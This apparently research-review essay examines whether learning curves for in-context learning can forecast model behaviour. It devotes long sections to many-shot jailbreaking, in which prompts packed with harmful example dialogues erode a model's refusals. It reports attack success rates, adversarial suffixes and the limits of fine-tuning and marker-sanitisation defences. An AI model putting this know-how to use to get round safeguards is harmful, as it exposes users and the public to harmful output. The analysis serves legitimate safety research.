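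The predictions matched simulations of linear attention, and depth also helped in experiments with standard, nonlinear attention. But applying the formula to a language model would require values of β and ν for prompts full of insults or film reviews, and nobody knows how to estimate these values from text. A behaviour such as an insulting tone also may not resemble a linear rule.

### Do language models learn like Bayesians?

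Two of these explanations assume that a model updates on examples roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but researchers disagree about this. In their survey of work on models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues list Gupta and colleagues' *Enough coin flips can make LLMs act Bayesian* (2025) among the studies that claim models approximate Bayesian learners. They list *Is in-context learning in large language models Bayesian?* by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) among those that find the learning algorithm varies with the task, the model's size and its stage of training. Other studies describe in-context learning as gradient descent.

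If the in-context learning algorithm changes with model size, a single formula whose constants vary smoothly with size may be the wrong kind of theory.

The regression task shows that these positions can overlap. When all the inputs vary equally and there is no noise, the best possible Bayesian estimate leaves an error of 1 − q until q reaches 1, the same error as the model with unlimited layers. Gradient descent reaches the Bayesian answer after enough steps but falls well short after one. So in this task, whether a model behaves like a Bayesian depends on its depth. That would naturally explain why larger models learn faster, but it also limits the improvement, because no model can extract more from the examples than an ideal Bayesian with the right prior.

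When Arora and colleagues fitted curves to real language models' behavior, formulas with no Bayesian basis fit about as well as the Bayesian law. The average error was 0.1628 for the Bayesian law and 0.1599 for the logistic curve, about the same as for the bounded power law. They conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how the models behave, but that they haven't proved it. They also point out that existing proofs concern toy models, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over everything in a web-sized training set may be beyond current models.

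The results of Bigelow and colleagues count partly against a strict version of the idea. If examples are independent and equally informative, an ideal Bayesian would add the same evidence for each, so α would be zero. The discount departs from this ideal, but a Bayesian who suspected that the examples were near-duplicates would also discount them, so the model could simply not be treating the examples as independent. Their formula also fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts, and averages can look orderly even if the model's response to any particular prompt isn't.

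Fitting more curves of the same kind is unlikely to distinguish the rival formulas, because their shapes are so similar. Shuffling the examples in the prompt would be a better test. The Bayesian law multiplies together the evidence from independent examples, so their order shouldn't matter, and a model whose answer changed substantially would not be following the law exactly. If larger models were less sensitive to order, that would suggest they come closer to the Bayesian ideal.

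### Predicting the effect from inside a model

None of these theories can yet use a language model's internals to predict how much faster a larger model will learn. The regression theory comes closest in principle because its formulas include depth and width, but it covers only regression. With the others, researchers must fit curves for each model size before they can draw conclusions about the effect of size.

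Two of them could be turned into predictions. In the toy attention model, the coefficient of the 1/n term depends on how widely the examples' vectors scatter and how sharply the answer responds to their average. Researchers could look in two models from the same family for a head that averages over examples, measure both quantities in short prompts, and calculate how the curves should differ in long ones. A stable exponent well below 1 after subtracting the floor would count against the mechanism, which allows only an exponent of 1.

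The steering experiments suggest a more direct way to estimate γ. If a direction in the activations represents the demonstrated behaviour, and moving along it changes the log odds by a known amount, then the distance each added example moves the activations along that direction shows how much evidence the example adds. Measuring this distance over the first few examples in an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model would give a value of γ for each. Those values could then predict how many shots each model needs, before anyone measures the rest of its curve.

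## Does safety training flatten the curve or only shift it?

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful behaviour. To make a forecast, we need to know which constants of the learning curve it changes. If it raises only the intercept C, the curve still falls towards the same floor, and a long enough prompt can reach any loss above that floor. If it raises the floor K above the loss at which harmful replies become common, no number of examples will make them common. Reducing the exponent to zero would make the curve flat.

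A smaller exponent that stays above zero only delays the harmful behaviour, but the delay can be very long. If the loss floor is zero, halving the exponent α squares the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, so a prompt that needed 30 examples would need 900.

### Ordinary safety training

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through two standard stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, and a second model scores them. Both stages raised the intercept for harmful replies, which means these replies became less likely without examples. Neither stage reduced the exponent, so adding examples still made harmful replies more likely at about the same rate.

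The plot for insulting replies during reinforcement learning shows losses between roughly 100 and 160 nats. If the floor is zero, C rose by at most about 60% between the checkpoints shown. A 60% rise would multiply the number of shots needed by about 2.6 if the exponent is 0.5, or by about 10 if it is 0.2.

Part of the rise may reflect a change in style. Each loss is summed over all the tokens of a fixed reply, so a model that would now word its insults differently gives that reply a lower probability. Anil and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for a rise in the loss on harmless replies. They also tested whether reinforcement learning had merely made the model's probabilities more extreme, but adjusting for this lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the total increase.

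They concede that a higher intercept may be enough protection for a model with a limited context window, but they note that the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. With an exponent of 0.5, a window that fits 2,500 times as many examples cancels a 50-fold increase in C. Other kinds of attack can also lower the intercept again.

### Training on prompts full of harmful examples

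Anil and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning on prompts that contained up to ten examples, some harmful and some harmless, and paired every prompt with a harmless reply. When they tested the model with up to 30 examples, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent was largely unchanged. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same effect in a smaller Claude 2.0 model, even when these prompts made up as much as half of the training mix.

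They also report no significant shift in the floor during either kind of training, but this is weaker evidence than the result for the intercept. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, 18% of the original reducible loss remains after 30 examples, so the curve is still too far from its floor to show where the floor is. Harmful replies kept getting more likely at three times the prompt length used in training, but the test can't show whether the curve would have levelled off after several hundred examples.

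Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model in one case. With 205 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. These success rates don't show whether the warnings shifted the curve, flattened it or raised its floor. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful in ordinary use.

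### The prior in small models

Arora and colleagues similarly asked, in Bayesian terms, whether post-training makes a model forget an unwanted behaviour or only lowers the behaviour's prior probability. To test this, they fine-tuned their toy models on samples from only one of the five random processes.

Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning changed the fitted priors much more than they changed the models' knowledge of each process. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach that point, but all the toy models are far smaller than commercial ones.

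The Bayesian law also fit the curves less well as fine-tuning continued. For the 16-layer model, its error relative to the mean probability rose from 0.029 after the least fine-tuning to 0.113 after the most. The other laws did no better. Part of the increase in relative error may come from how it is calculated, because dividing the same absolute error by a smaller mean probability gives a larger result.

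Direct preference optimisation changed more than the prior or the intercept. The method trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour one over the other. Here the preferred output came from the favoured process and the rejected one from another. Training lowered the probability of typical outputs even for the favoured process, a known problem with a method that rewards only the difference between the two. Every law fitted worse as training continued. In the models trained for an equal number of steps, which left the small ones undertrained, no law could describe the curves at all. A flatter curve would not by itself have been a success, because the training also damaged the behaviour it was supposed to promote.

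### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues tested a real model by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version on harmful requests and questions about three personality traits. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples those behaviours still took over. They conclude that instruction tuning reduces the prior of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from examples.

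Their other fitted constants don't entirely support this. The efficiency in the table scales how much each example counts, and the limit is the probability of the demonstrated answer after unlimited examples. Each personality trait has two limits, one for answers that show the trait and one for answers that don't.

| Behaviour | Efficiency, base | Efficiency, tuned | Limit, base | Limit, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
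| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 85% | 39% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

The columns in each pair differ, which would not happen if only the prior had changed. The floor for harmful requests rises from 0.17 to 0.94 nats, while the floor for the personality questions falls almost to zero. The efficiencies also differ by factors of two to four, though efficiency alone doesn't measure the evidence per example.

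These constants may be unreliable. The base model's performance deteriorated in long prompts, which the law can represent only as a lower limit. For the tuned model, the fit error was about 19% of the mean probability on harmful requests and about 2% on the personality questions. The lower prior is believable, but these fits don't show that only the prior changed.

### Two forecasts for the same training

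Even if safety training changes only the starting point, the number of extra examples needed to produce a harmful behaviour depends heavily on which law is right.

Under the power law, raising ln C by one multiplies the number of shots needed by e^(1/α), which is about 7 when α is 0.5 and about 150 when α is 0.2. Under the Bayesian law, cutting the prior tenfold adds only about five shots if each shot provides 0.5 nats of evidence.

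These figures exaggerate the disagreement because they describe different amounts of training. A harmful answer with a probability of 1% without examples has a loss of 4.6 nats. Raising ln C by one increases that loss to 12.5 nats, which makes the answer about 2,700 times less likely. Under the Bayesian law, that reduction would add about 16 shots.

For a fairer comparison, the table starts from the same probability without examples and shows how many examples it takes for the probability of a harmful answer to reach 50%. The figures are invented and use the bounded power law with a floor of zero, with n_c set so that both laws agree before training.

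| Probability without examples | Bayesian law, 0.5 nats per shot | Power law, α = 0.5 | Power law, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before training) | 9 shots | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 21 | 70 |
| 0.01% | 18 | 37 | 290 |
| 0.0001% | 28 | 84 | 2,200 |

The Bayesian forecast is more pessimistic about safety. Under it, training that makes a harmful answer 10,000 times less likely only triples the number of examples needed to elicit that answer, whereas under a power law with a small exponent, the same training multiplies the number by more than 200.

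To decide between the laws, researchers could test the same prompts on a model before and after safety training. Under the power law, training multiplies the loss above the floor by the same factor at every number of shots. Under the Bayesian law, it subtracts the same amount from the log odds at every number of shots. In the example where the probability starts at 0.1% after training, the Bayesian law predicts 9% after nine shots and the power law predicts 35%. After 20 shots, the Bayesian law predicts 96% and the power law with α = 0.5 predicts 49%. A fairly small experiment could detect differences this large.

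Yes-or-no questions would suit this test best, because their floor can be close to zero and the odds are easy to measure. In free text, an unknown floor and changes in wording could hide the pattern.

A constant difference in log odds would show that the prior had shifted, but not that a few more examples could undo the shift. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, later examples count for less. With their α at 0.5, the cut from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of shots needed from 9 to 21, the same as in the power-law column. A forecast therefore requires both the size of the shift and the rate at which evidence accumulates.

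### A later defence that reduced the slope

If neither quantity stayed constant, training would have changed how much the examples affect the model. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can do this. Panickssery also worked on the Claude experiments, which had found no such effect.

They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included prompts full of harmful or insulting replies, each prompt followed by a proper reply, as well as ordinary conversations and number puzzles that have to be learned from examples. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model removes the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, so that a dialogue inside a user's message no longer looks real. Half of the harmful training prompts used the standard markers and half used substitutes.

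Each slope in the table is the change in the log of the per-token loss when the number of examples doubles. A negative slope means harmful replies become more likely with more examples. The first set and the insults come from the same sources as the training data, while the other two sets are new.

| Test set | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
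| Harmful requests 2 | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests 3 | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Fine-tuning removed the downward slope in three of the four sets. For insults, the slope had been −0.013 before any defence, so sanitisation alone didn't change it. With 48 examples of insults in the prompt, two language models acting as judges rated 97–100% of the fine-tuned model's replies appropriate, compared with 3–4% of the original model's.

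Ackerman and Panickssery interpret the flatter slope as a change in the exponent. But they didn't subtract a floor, so their exponents are only apparent, and a higher floor would also flatten the slope. Either change would be a real improvement, but with a smaller exponent the harmful replies might still return in a very long prompt, while a high enough floor would rule them out.

The loss on the first set of harmful requests was still falling. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful replies at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the window they used. The estimate is rough. Extending their fitted line gives about 550 examples, and the stated uncertainty in the slope alone allows a range of about 200 to 2,200. They also assume that harmful replies begin at a loss of about 1 nat per token. With sanitisation alone, the original model's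 loss on the same set was already slightly below that level, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate.

Ackerman and Panickssery believe this training reduced the slope, unlike that of the Claude models, because it used substitute markers. Their evidence is that without the markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may matter just as much. Theirs contained up to 49 harmful replies or 65 insults, while those of Anil and colleagues contained at most ten. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only up to 48 examples, so they did not test prompts longer than those seen in training, where the defence of the Claude models had fallen short.

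They argue that a later downturn is unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope up to hundreds of examples. But those longer curves came from models without this fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about a curve that the fine-tuning has flattened. Testing the same model with several hundred examples would be more informative.

The experiment also covers only one model size. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation worked partly because an 8-billion-parameter model is too weak to make sense of unfamiliar markers. If so, sanitisation would protect larger models less.

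### The cost to ordinary in-context learning

Anil and colleagues found that learning from harmless examples follows the same kind of power law as learning from harmful ones. If both depend on the same mechanism, a defence that flattens the curve for harmful examples could also flatten the curve for harmless ones.

In one set of experiments, targeted supervised fine-tuning reduced the slope for harmless replies to about zero but left the slope for harmful ones largely unchanged. The flat slope doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning damaged in-context learning, because a model that already gives the desired kind of reply without examples has nothing more to learn from them. A new task would test for damage better, since the model couldn't have learned the answers during fine-tuning.

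Ackerman and Panickssery ran a test of this kind. Each example showed 16 ones and zeros followed by a matching list of the words "even" and "odd", and the model had to work out the rule without instructions. With between 1 and 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped to preserve the skill that task requires.

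The other drawbacks were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and it scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test compared with 7.85, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In long, harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the same judges assessed friendly exchanges one at a time, they rarely called either model's replies inappropriate, so the preference seems to be mostly about style.

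Some of the methods that Ackerman and Panickssery rejected show how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of learning. They tried altering the model's activations to help it distinguish its own words from the user's, but weak changes didn't stop the harmful replies, and strong ones also disrupted ordinary use of the context. Another version of the fine-tuning trained the model to predict the harmful replies inside the prompt as well as the proper reply at the end. It flattened the slopes very well and passed the other tests, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour itself.

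## Can a fitted curve predict what more examples will do?

Ackerman and Panickssery used a line fitted to at most 48 examples to forecast harmful replies at about 256, but they didn't check the forecast. Checking it would require hiding the later part of a curve, fitting a formula to the early part, and comparing the forecast with the hidden points. A good fit to the early points doesn't test the forecast, because formulas that agree within the measured range can disagree widely outside it.

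### Forecasts from the first 5% of a curve

Arora and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this kind on their toy models' curves for the five random processes, where each example is a short string of symbols. They fitted every law to the first 5% of the points and measured its error on the other 95%. The models could read 1,024 tokens, enough for about 250 three-symbol strings or 90 ten-symbol strings, so the first 5% covered about 13 examples with three-symbol strings and 5 with ten-symbol strings.

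The table gives the errors as a share of the mean probability. The errors in the third column come from a separate fit to the whole curve. The number of constants is the total for all five processes.

| Law | Constants | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error on the last 95% when fitted to the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 16 | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 15 | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Logistic | 20 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
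| Bounded power law | 20 | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Bayesian, untied | 31 | 2.7% | 18.2% |

When the laws were fitted to the whole curve, their errors differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In the forecasts, the largest error was nearly four times the smallest, and their ranking almost reversed. The Bayesian law with 16 constants fit worst but forecast best, while the untied version fit second best but forecast worst.

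Too much flexibility probably explains most of this. The untied law has 25 constants for how likely each process is to produce the output of every process, but the curves show only five of them directly. The other 20 can take almost any values that help match the first few points, and those values then distort the forecast. The 16-constant version reduces these 20 to five by making some of them equal. Which ones it makes equal also matters, since another 16-constant version had a forecast error of 6.0%.

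The bounded power law has a similar weakness. Before the loss has fallen far, a small n_c with a small exponent gives almost the same curve as a large n_c with a large exponent. For example, the invented curves 2(1 + n/10)^(−0.5) and 2(1 + n/21)^(−1) stay within 0.02 nats of each other over the first five shots. At 100 shots, the first gives a loss of 0.60 nats (a probability of 55%) and the second gives 0.35 nats (71%).

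### How much of the curve a forecast needs

Arora and colleagues repeated the test with larger shares of each curve. These errors are averages of their published results for each of five model depths.

| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power law | Logistic | Bounded power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
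| 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The Bayesian law predicts better only when fitted to 5% of the curve. With 10%, the plain power law is slightly better on average and better in each of the three deepest models. With 20%, the choice of law hardly matters. Arora and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian approach seems better at extrapolating from a few shots, but this holds only for the very shortest prompts.

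A forecast's reliability also depends on how far it extends past the fitted data, which is better measured in doublings than in number of examples. Going from 5% of a curve to all of it takes 4.3 doublings, while going from 20% takes 2.3. Ackerman and Panickssery's forecast from 48 examples to 256 spans 2.4 doublings, about the distance at which the toy forecasts became reliable. But they were forecasting a real model's behaviour after a defence had nearly flattened its curve, which is much harder.

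Fitting a law to more of the curve didn't always improve its forecast. For the 8-layer model, the Bayesian law's forecast error rose from 4.2% to 5.2% when it was fitted to the first 10% of the curve instead of the first 5%. For the 4-layer model, the logistic curve's error rose from 10.0% to 12.5%. A forecaster with only one fit would have had no warning, but fitting several laws to the same early points gives some, because if their forecasts disagree, the real uncertainty is at least that large.

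The test has two weaknesses. It doesn't compare the fitted curves with the simplest forecast, that the probability stays where it was at the last measured shot, so the fits may do well partly because the true curves soon flatten. It also measures error in raw probabilities, so mistakes about rare events barely increase the measured error. A forecast of 0.1% when the truth is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten but adds less than one percentage point of error. If a harmful behaviour starts out rare, a developer most needs accurate forecasts in this low-probability range.

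### No hidden points for real models

Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models but published no such forecasts for them. They say their law accurately predicts how several of these models behave, but here "predicts" means that the law matches the same full curves it was fitted to.

Even those fits were often poor on harmful requests. The Bayesian law's error was 35% of the mean probability for Llama 3.1 405B, 81% for Llama 3.2 3B and 121% for the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The other laws did about equally badly on these three models, so the cause may be noise, since each curve averages only 50 prompts, or a shape that none of the laws can describe. For Gemma 7B, however, the error was 42% with the Bayesian and logistic laws, 58% with the bounded power law and 63% with the plain power law, so the choice of law mattered even without extrapolation.

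The same 405-billion-parameter model was far more predictable on yes-or-no questions about personality traits, where the Bayesian law's error was between 0.8% and 1.5%. Judging by these fits, forecasts are much more likely to be accurate when the answer is a single word.

### Forecasting a success rate

A poor choice of measure can ruin a forecast as easily as a poor choice of formula. Anil and colleagues fitted their power laws to losses, and say that such laws can be used to forecast how long a prompt an attack needs. They also published how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful reply. For requests involving deception, it gave one 18.4% of the time after 32 examples and 36.7% after 64. The table extends three simple curves through those two points.

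| Curve through the first two points | Forecast for 128 examples | Forecast for 205 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Power law: each doubling multiplies the rate by the same factor | 73% | 118% |
| Simple Bayesian law: each example multiplies the odds by the same factor | 79% | 97% |
| Logistic curve: each doubling multiplies the odds by the same factor | 60% | 74% |
| *Measured rate* | *51%* | *73%* |

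The rate doubled between 32 and 64 examples, and a power law that continues at that pace eventually exceeds 100%. The logistic curve can't exceed 100%, and it comes within two percentage points of the measured rate at 205 examples. A power law can still work for loss, because loss has no upper limit and can approach a floor smoothly.

That close match is mostly luck. The same curve was nine points too high at 128 examples, and two data points are weak evidence. The calculation gives much worse results for the other three kinds of request.

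| Kind of request | 32 examples | 64 examples | Logistic forecast for 205 | Measured at 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 18% | 37% | 74% | 73% |
| Discrimination | 8% | 33% | 90% | 68% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 12% | 31% | 78% | 57% |
| Violence or hatred | 4% | 14% | 61% | 39% |

The logistic forecast is 21 or 22 percentage points too high for each of the other three. A power law through the same data points would exceed 100% for all four.

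Chance accounts for some of these misses. All the published rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that each comes from 256 prompts. If so, and if the errors at 32 and 64 examples are independent, the forecast for deception could fall between about 55% and 87%. The range for discrimination is 76% to 96%, which still excludes the measured 68%, so that curve did rise more slowly than the logistic formula predicts.

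Adding more points wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A logistic curve requires the log odds to rise by the same amount with each doubling of the number of examples. In the deception data, they rose by 1.3 between 16 and 32 examples, by 0.9 over the next doubling and by 0.6 over the one after that. Between 128 and 205 examples, they rose at a rate of 1.4 per doubling.

### From loss to success

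Loss can reveal a change before any harmful reply appears. With up to 16 examples of replies about violence or hatred, Claude 2.0 gave at most one harmful reply in 256 at any prompt length. The rate reached 14% at 64 examples and 39% at 205. A developer who stopped at 16 examples and counted only harmful replies would have had nothing to extrapolate. Anil and colleagues used losses partly because they can show progress even when success is very rare.

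A forecast of loss is hard to convert into a success rate. The plots for the four kinds of request show losses between roughly 400 and 560 nats, each for one particular harmful reply, so the probability of that exact wording is practically zero throughout. But any harmful reply counts as a success, and the number of possible wordings is enormous. A fall of 50 nats therefore means that the demonstrated reply has become far more likely, but we can't tell from it whether the model will comply 1% of the time or half the time.

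The four kinds of request show that loss curves can be only loosely connected to success rates. Anil and colleagues point out that the curves have similar exponents despite the different content, but the success rates at 205 examples range from 39% to 73%. Differences in the intercept don't reliably explain this range either, since a reply can have a high loss just because it is long or unusually worded.

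Arora and colleagues used a measure between the two. For harmful requests, they recorded the probability that a reply would begin with "Here is how". This avoids scoring hundreds of tokens, but a model can begin that way and then give a harmless answer, or comply without using those words. The curve's shape may be useful even if its height isn't the real success rate.

The problem almost disappears with yes-or-no questions, because the loss on a single question converts directly into the probability of the answer. Averaging over questions brings back some error, but this is still another reason personality questions are better suited to forecasting than free text.

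Success rates are also a problem because someone has to decide what counts as a success. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 as the judge, and it agreed with the hand labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. A separate part of their team repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 29% to 64% for the four kinds of request in the main experiment. A forecast success rate may therefore not hold for a different set of requests or a different judge.

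Researchers could avoid this problem by forecasting the loss and then converting it to a success rate, using a separate curve measured at prompt lengths where both are available. This would work only if the same loss meant the same success rate in short and long prompts, which they would have to check on prompts left out of the fit.

### Different examples, different curves

Every curve so far relies on the additional examples resembling the earlier ones, though some changes to the prompt do little damage to a forecast. In a prompt full of insults, Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the intercept but hardly affected the slope, so a slope measured in one format could help forecast results in another.

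Changing the subject of the examples had a greater effect. When the final request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed to produce harmful replies, while a mixture of every subject except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A curve plotted against the number of examples doesn't show their variety, which in this case determined whether the curve rose at all.

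A developer also can't assume that a change seen without examples will persist as examples are added. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by automated search to weaken a model's refusals. The suffix greatly increased the probability of a harmful reply without examples but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts. Someone who measured its effect only at zero shots and lowered the whole curve by that amount would have overestimated the danger.

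### Curves that level off or turn down

A formula with a floor can describe a curve that levels off, but forecasting early requires estimating that floor before the curve gets near it. None of the four laws can describe a later decline.

In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) asked models to do arithmetic under an unfamiliar rule, with addition before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20 instead of 11. They used five sets of 200 expressions to test two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and two DeepSeek models, with one of each pair designed for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy leveled off at about 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50.

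The levelling off is better documented than the decline. Fioravanti and colleagues say that the pattern held across all their datasets, prompts and ways of choosing examples, but they plot only the Gemini models on one dataset and give no figures for the decline. Elsewhere they say that they varied the number of examples from 0 to 50, so it is unclear how many longer prompts they ran. They suggest that long prompts overload the model, but they didn't test this.

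A simpler explanation may account for the levelling off. The prompt states the rule in words, so the examples mainly show how to lay out the steps. Most of the remaining errors are probably slips in long calculations, which more examples don't prevent. The results for the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fit this explanation. Ten random examples raised its accuracy from 63.5% to 90.5% on the simplest expressions and from 35.0% to 48.3% on harder ones. On the most deeply nested expressions, accuracy was 14.5% without examples and 13.7% with them.

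Choosing better examples raised accuracy in cases where adding more did not. On one of the harder sets, the reasoning version of Gemini scored 46.5% without examples and 67.5% with ten random ones. It scored 76.5% with ten simpler expressions that it had previously got wrong, each with a worked solution. On the simplest set, the reasoning version of DeepSeek fell from 95.5% to 80.5% with ten random examples, but scored 94% to 96% with ten chosen ones. That comparison comes from a single run. Still, these results suggest that the level at which a curve settles depends on the examples as well as on the model and the task.

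Some tasks level off well after ten examples. Anil and colleagues cite several studies of many-shot prompting, including Agarwal and colleagues' *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), in which returns often diminished only after very many examples. In their own attacks, Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in the rate of harmful replies in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. The rate for discrimination may have been close to a plateau, though. Between 128 and 205 examples, it rose only three percentage points from 64%, but it would have reached 81% if its log odds had kept rising as before.

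The small models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* showed clearer declines. If a law that assumes steady improvement were fitted to the rising part of such a curve, it would predict further gains where performance actually fell.

If a developer expects a useful skill to keep improving with more examples and it declines instead, the longer prompts waste money and give worse answers. If a harmful behaviour declines in the same way, the forecast overstates the risk, which is the safer mistake. It is more dangerous when the success rate of a harmful behaviour stays near zero in every affordable test and rises later, as it did for violent requests.

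### Near the end of the context window

Arora and colleagues dropped the last 10% of each context window because they found that many models deteriorated near the end. They used windows of 4,000 tokens for the Gemma models and about 8,000 for the Llama models, so their fits cover roughly the first 3,600 and 7,200 tokens.

This omission makes sense if the aim is to describe how a model learns from examples. The missing part is only 0.15 of a doubling, and a few bad points there could distort the constants for the rest of the curve. But the omission also removes a failure that a forecast would need to include, so the fitted curves are likely to be too optimistic for a developer who wants to predict how a model will perform with a completely full window.

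The deterioration also began at 90% of the window, before the prompt reached the limit. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) describes a context-aware law that multiplies predicted performance by a penalty only once a prompt exceeds the window, so it can't account for this decline. Qiu notes that existing laws for context cover only particular mechanisms, and distinguishes a model's failure to use material correctly placed in its prompt from missing or badly chosen material. A curve plotted against the number of examples can't show which of these problems is present.

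A fitted curve also can't show whether performance declines because of too many examples or too many tokens. Shortening each example would help to separate the two. If performance still turned down at the same number of examples, the likely cause would be the number itself or something about repetition. If it turned down at the same number of tokens, the cause would be the length of the prompt, and the developer could fit in more of the shorter examples before performance declined. The position of the downturn in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to another with longer or shorter examples.

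### Extending the window changes the model

A developer can make room for more examples by training a version of the model with a longer context window, but the old curve may not apply to the new version, even for short prompts. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) found that long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open OLMo 3 models consistently scored below their short-window counterparts, both with a few examples and with none. The windows were 128,000 tokens versus 4,000 for Phi-3, and about 65,000 versus 8,000 for OLMo 3. The long-window versions also had additional training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of window length.

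Their main experiment does so more carefully. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of long books, changing only the length of the training window. They tested every model on short questions without examples. Scores on language understanding and general knowledge were best with training windows of about 2,048 tokens, and prediction of ordinary text was best with about 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance declined at every model size. This effect is different from the decline with more examples in the prompt, because the test prompts didn't get longer.

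Uzunoglu and colleagues think that when a model's training window contains plenty of relevant text, the model stores less of that information in its weights. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions accompanied by eight documents and varied how many came from the question's own field. Training with more relevant documents made the models more accurate on test questions with helpful documents, but less accurate on questions with no documents or misleading ones. Such training would lower the start of a learning curve and raise its end, so the curve would look steeper partly because the model had stored less information in its weights.

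The number of worked examples in training can also affect how readily a model follows false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on four artificial tasks and tested each with as many examples as it had seen in training. On bit and string operations, models trained with more examples depended more on those in the prompt, and their accuracy approached chance when the prompt's examples followed a false rule. On arithmetic with remainders, the number of examples made no difference. Relying on an old curve would therefore be riskier for some tasks than for others.

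The pretraining experiments used models of up to 750 million parameters, so the window lengths that worked best in them don't carry over to current large models. Before relying on the old curve, a developer who has extended a model's window can run the new version on a few of the original short prompts. If the results differ from the old ones by more than chance would explain, the old curve fails even on short prompts, where it should be most accurate, and any forecast for the longer window needs a new fit.

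## Can curves from smaller or older models predict larger and newer ones?

A model that doesn't exist yet can't be tested, so a forecast of its curve has to rely on how the curve changed between existing models. This is easiest for a larger model in the same family, where size is the main change. It is harder for a different family or for a later generation, which usually has new post-training and often a longer context window. A formula that works within one family can fail on another family or a later generation.

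Anil and colleagues present their double scaling law as a way to predict results for different model sizes, but they report no test on a size left out of the fit. The two best tests use other formulas, and neither covers a whole in-context learning curve for a model larger than those used in the fit.

### A larger model from the same recipe

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, ran the cleanest test within a single family. They trained models of five sizes, from 31 million to 821 million parameters (leaving out those that encode vocabulary). Each model trained first on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and then on sequences of about 32,000. The researchers varied the amount of both kinds of training, with 25 combinations for each of the four smaller sizes and nine for the largest, and fitted this formula:

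loss = A/N^a + B_s/D_s^(b_s) + B_l/D_l^(b_l) + K

N is the number of parameters, D_s is the number of training tokens in the short sequences, and D_l is the number in the long ones. The other letters are fitted constants.

The loss covers only tokens that depend on distant text. To find them, Qiao and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B over government reports. They kept a token if the model predicted it well from the full 32,000 tokens but much worse from a stretch of about 4,000. A name that appears early in a report and again many pages later might qualify.

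They then fitted the formula to the four smaller sizes, up to 245 million parameters, and predicted the results for the largest, which has 3.4 times as many. The average error was below 2% of the loss. For a loss of 2 nats, that is less than 0.04 nats, or about 4% of the probability. In a second experiment, a fit to the smaller models also tracked the largest one through about 100 billion tokens of long sequences. That is more than eight times as many as any fitted model had received.

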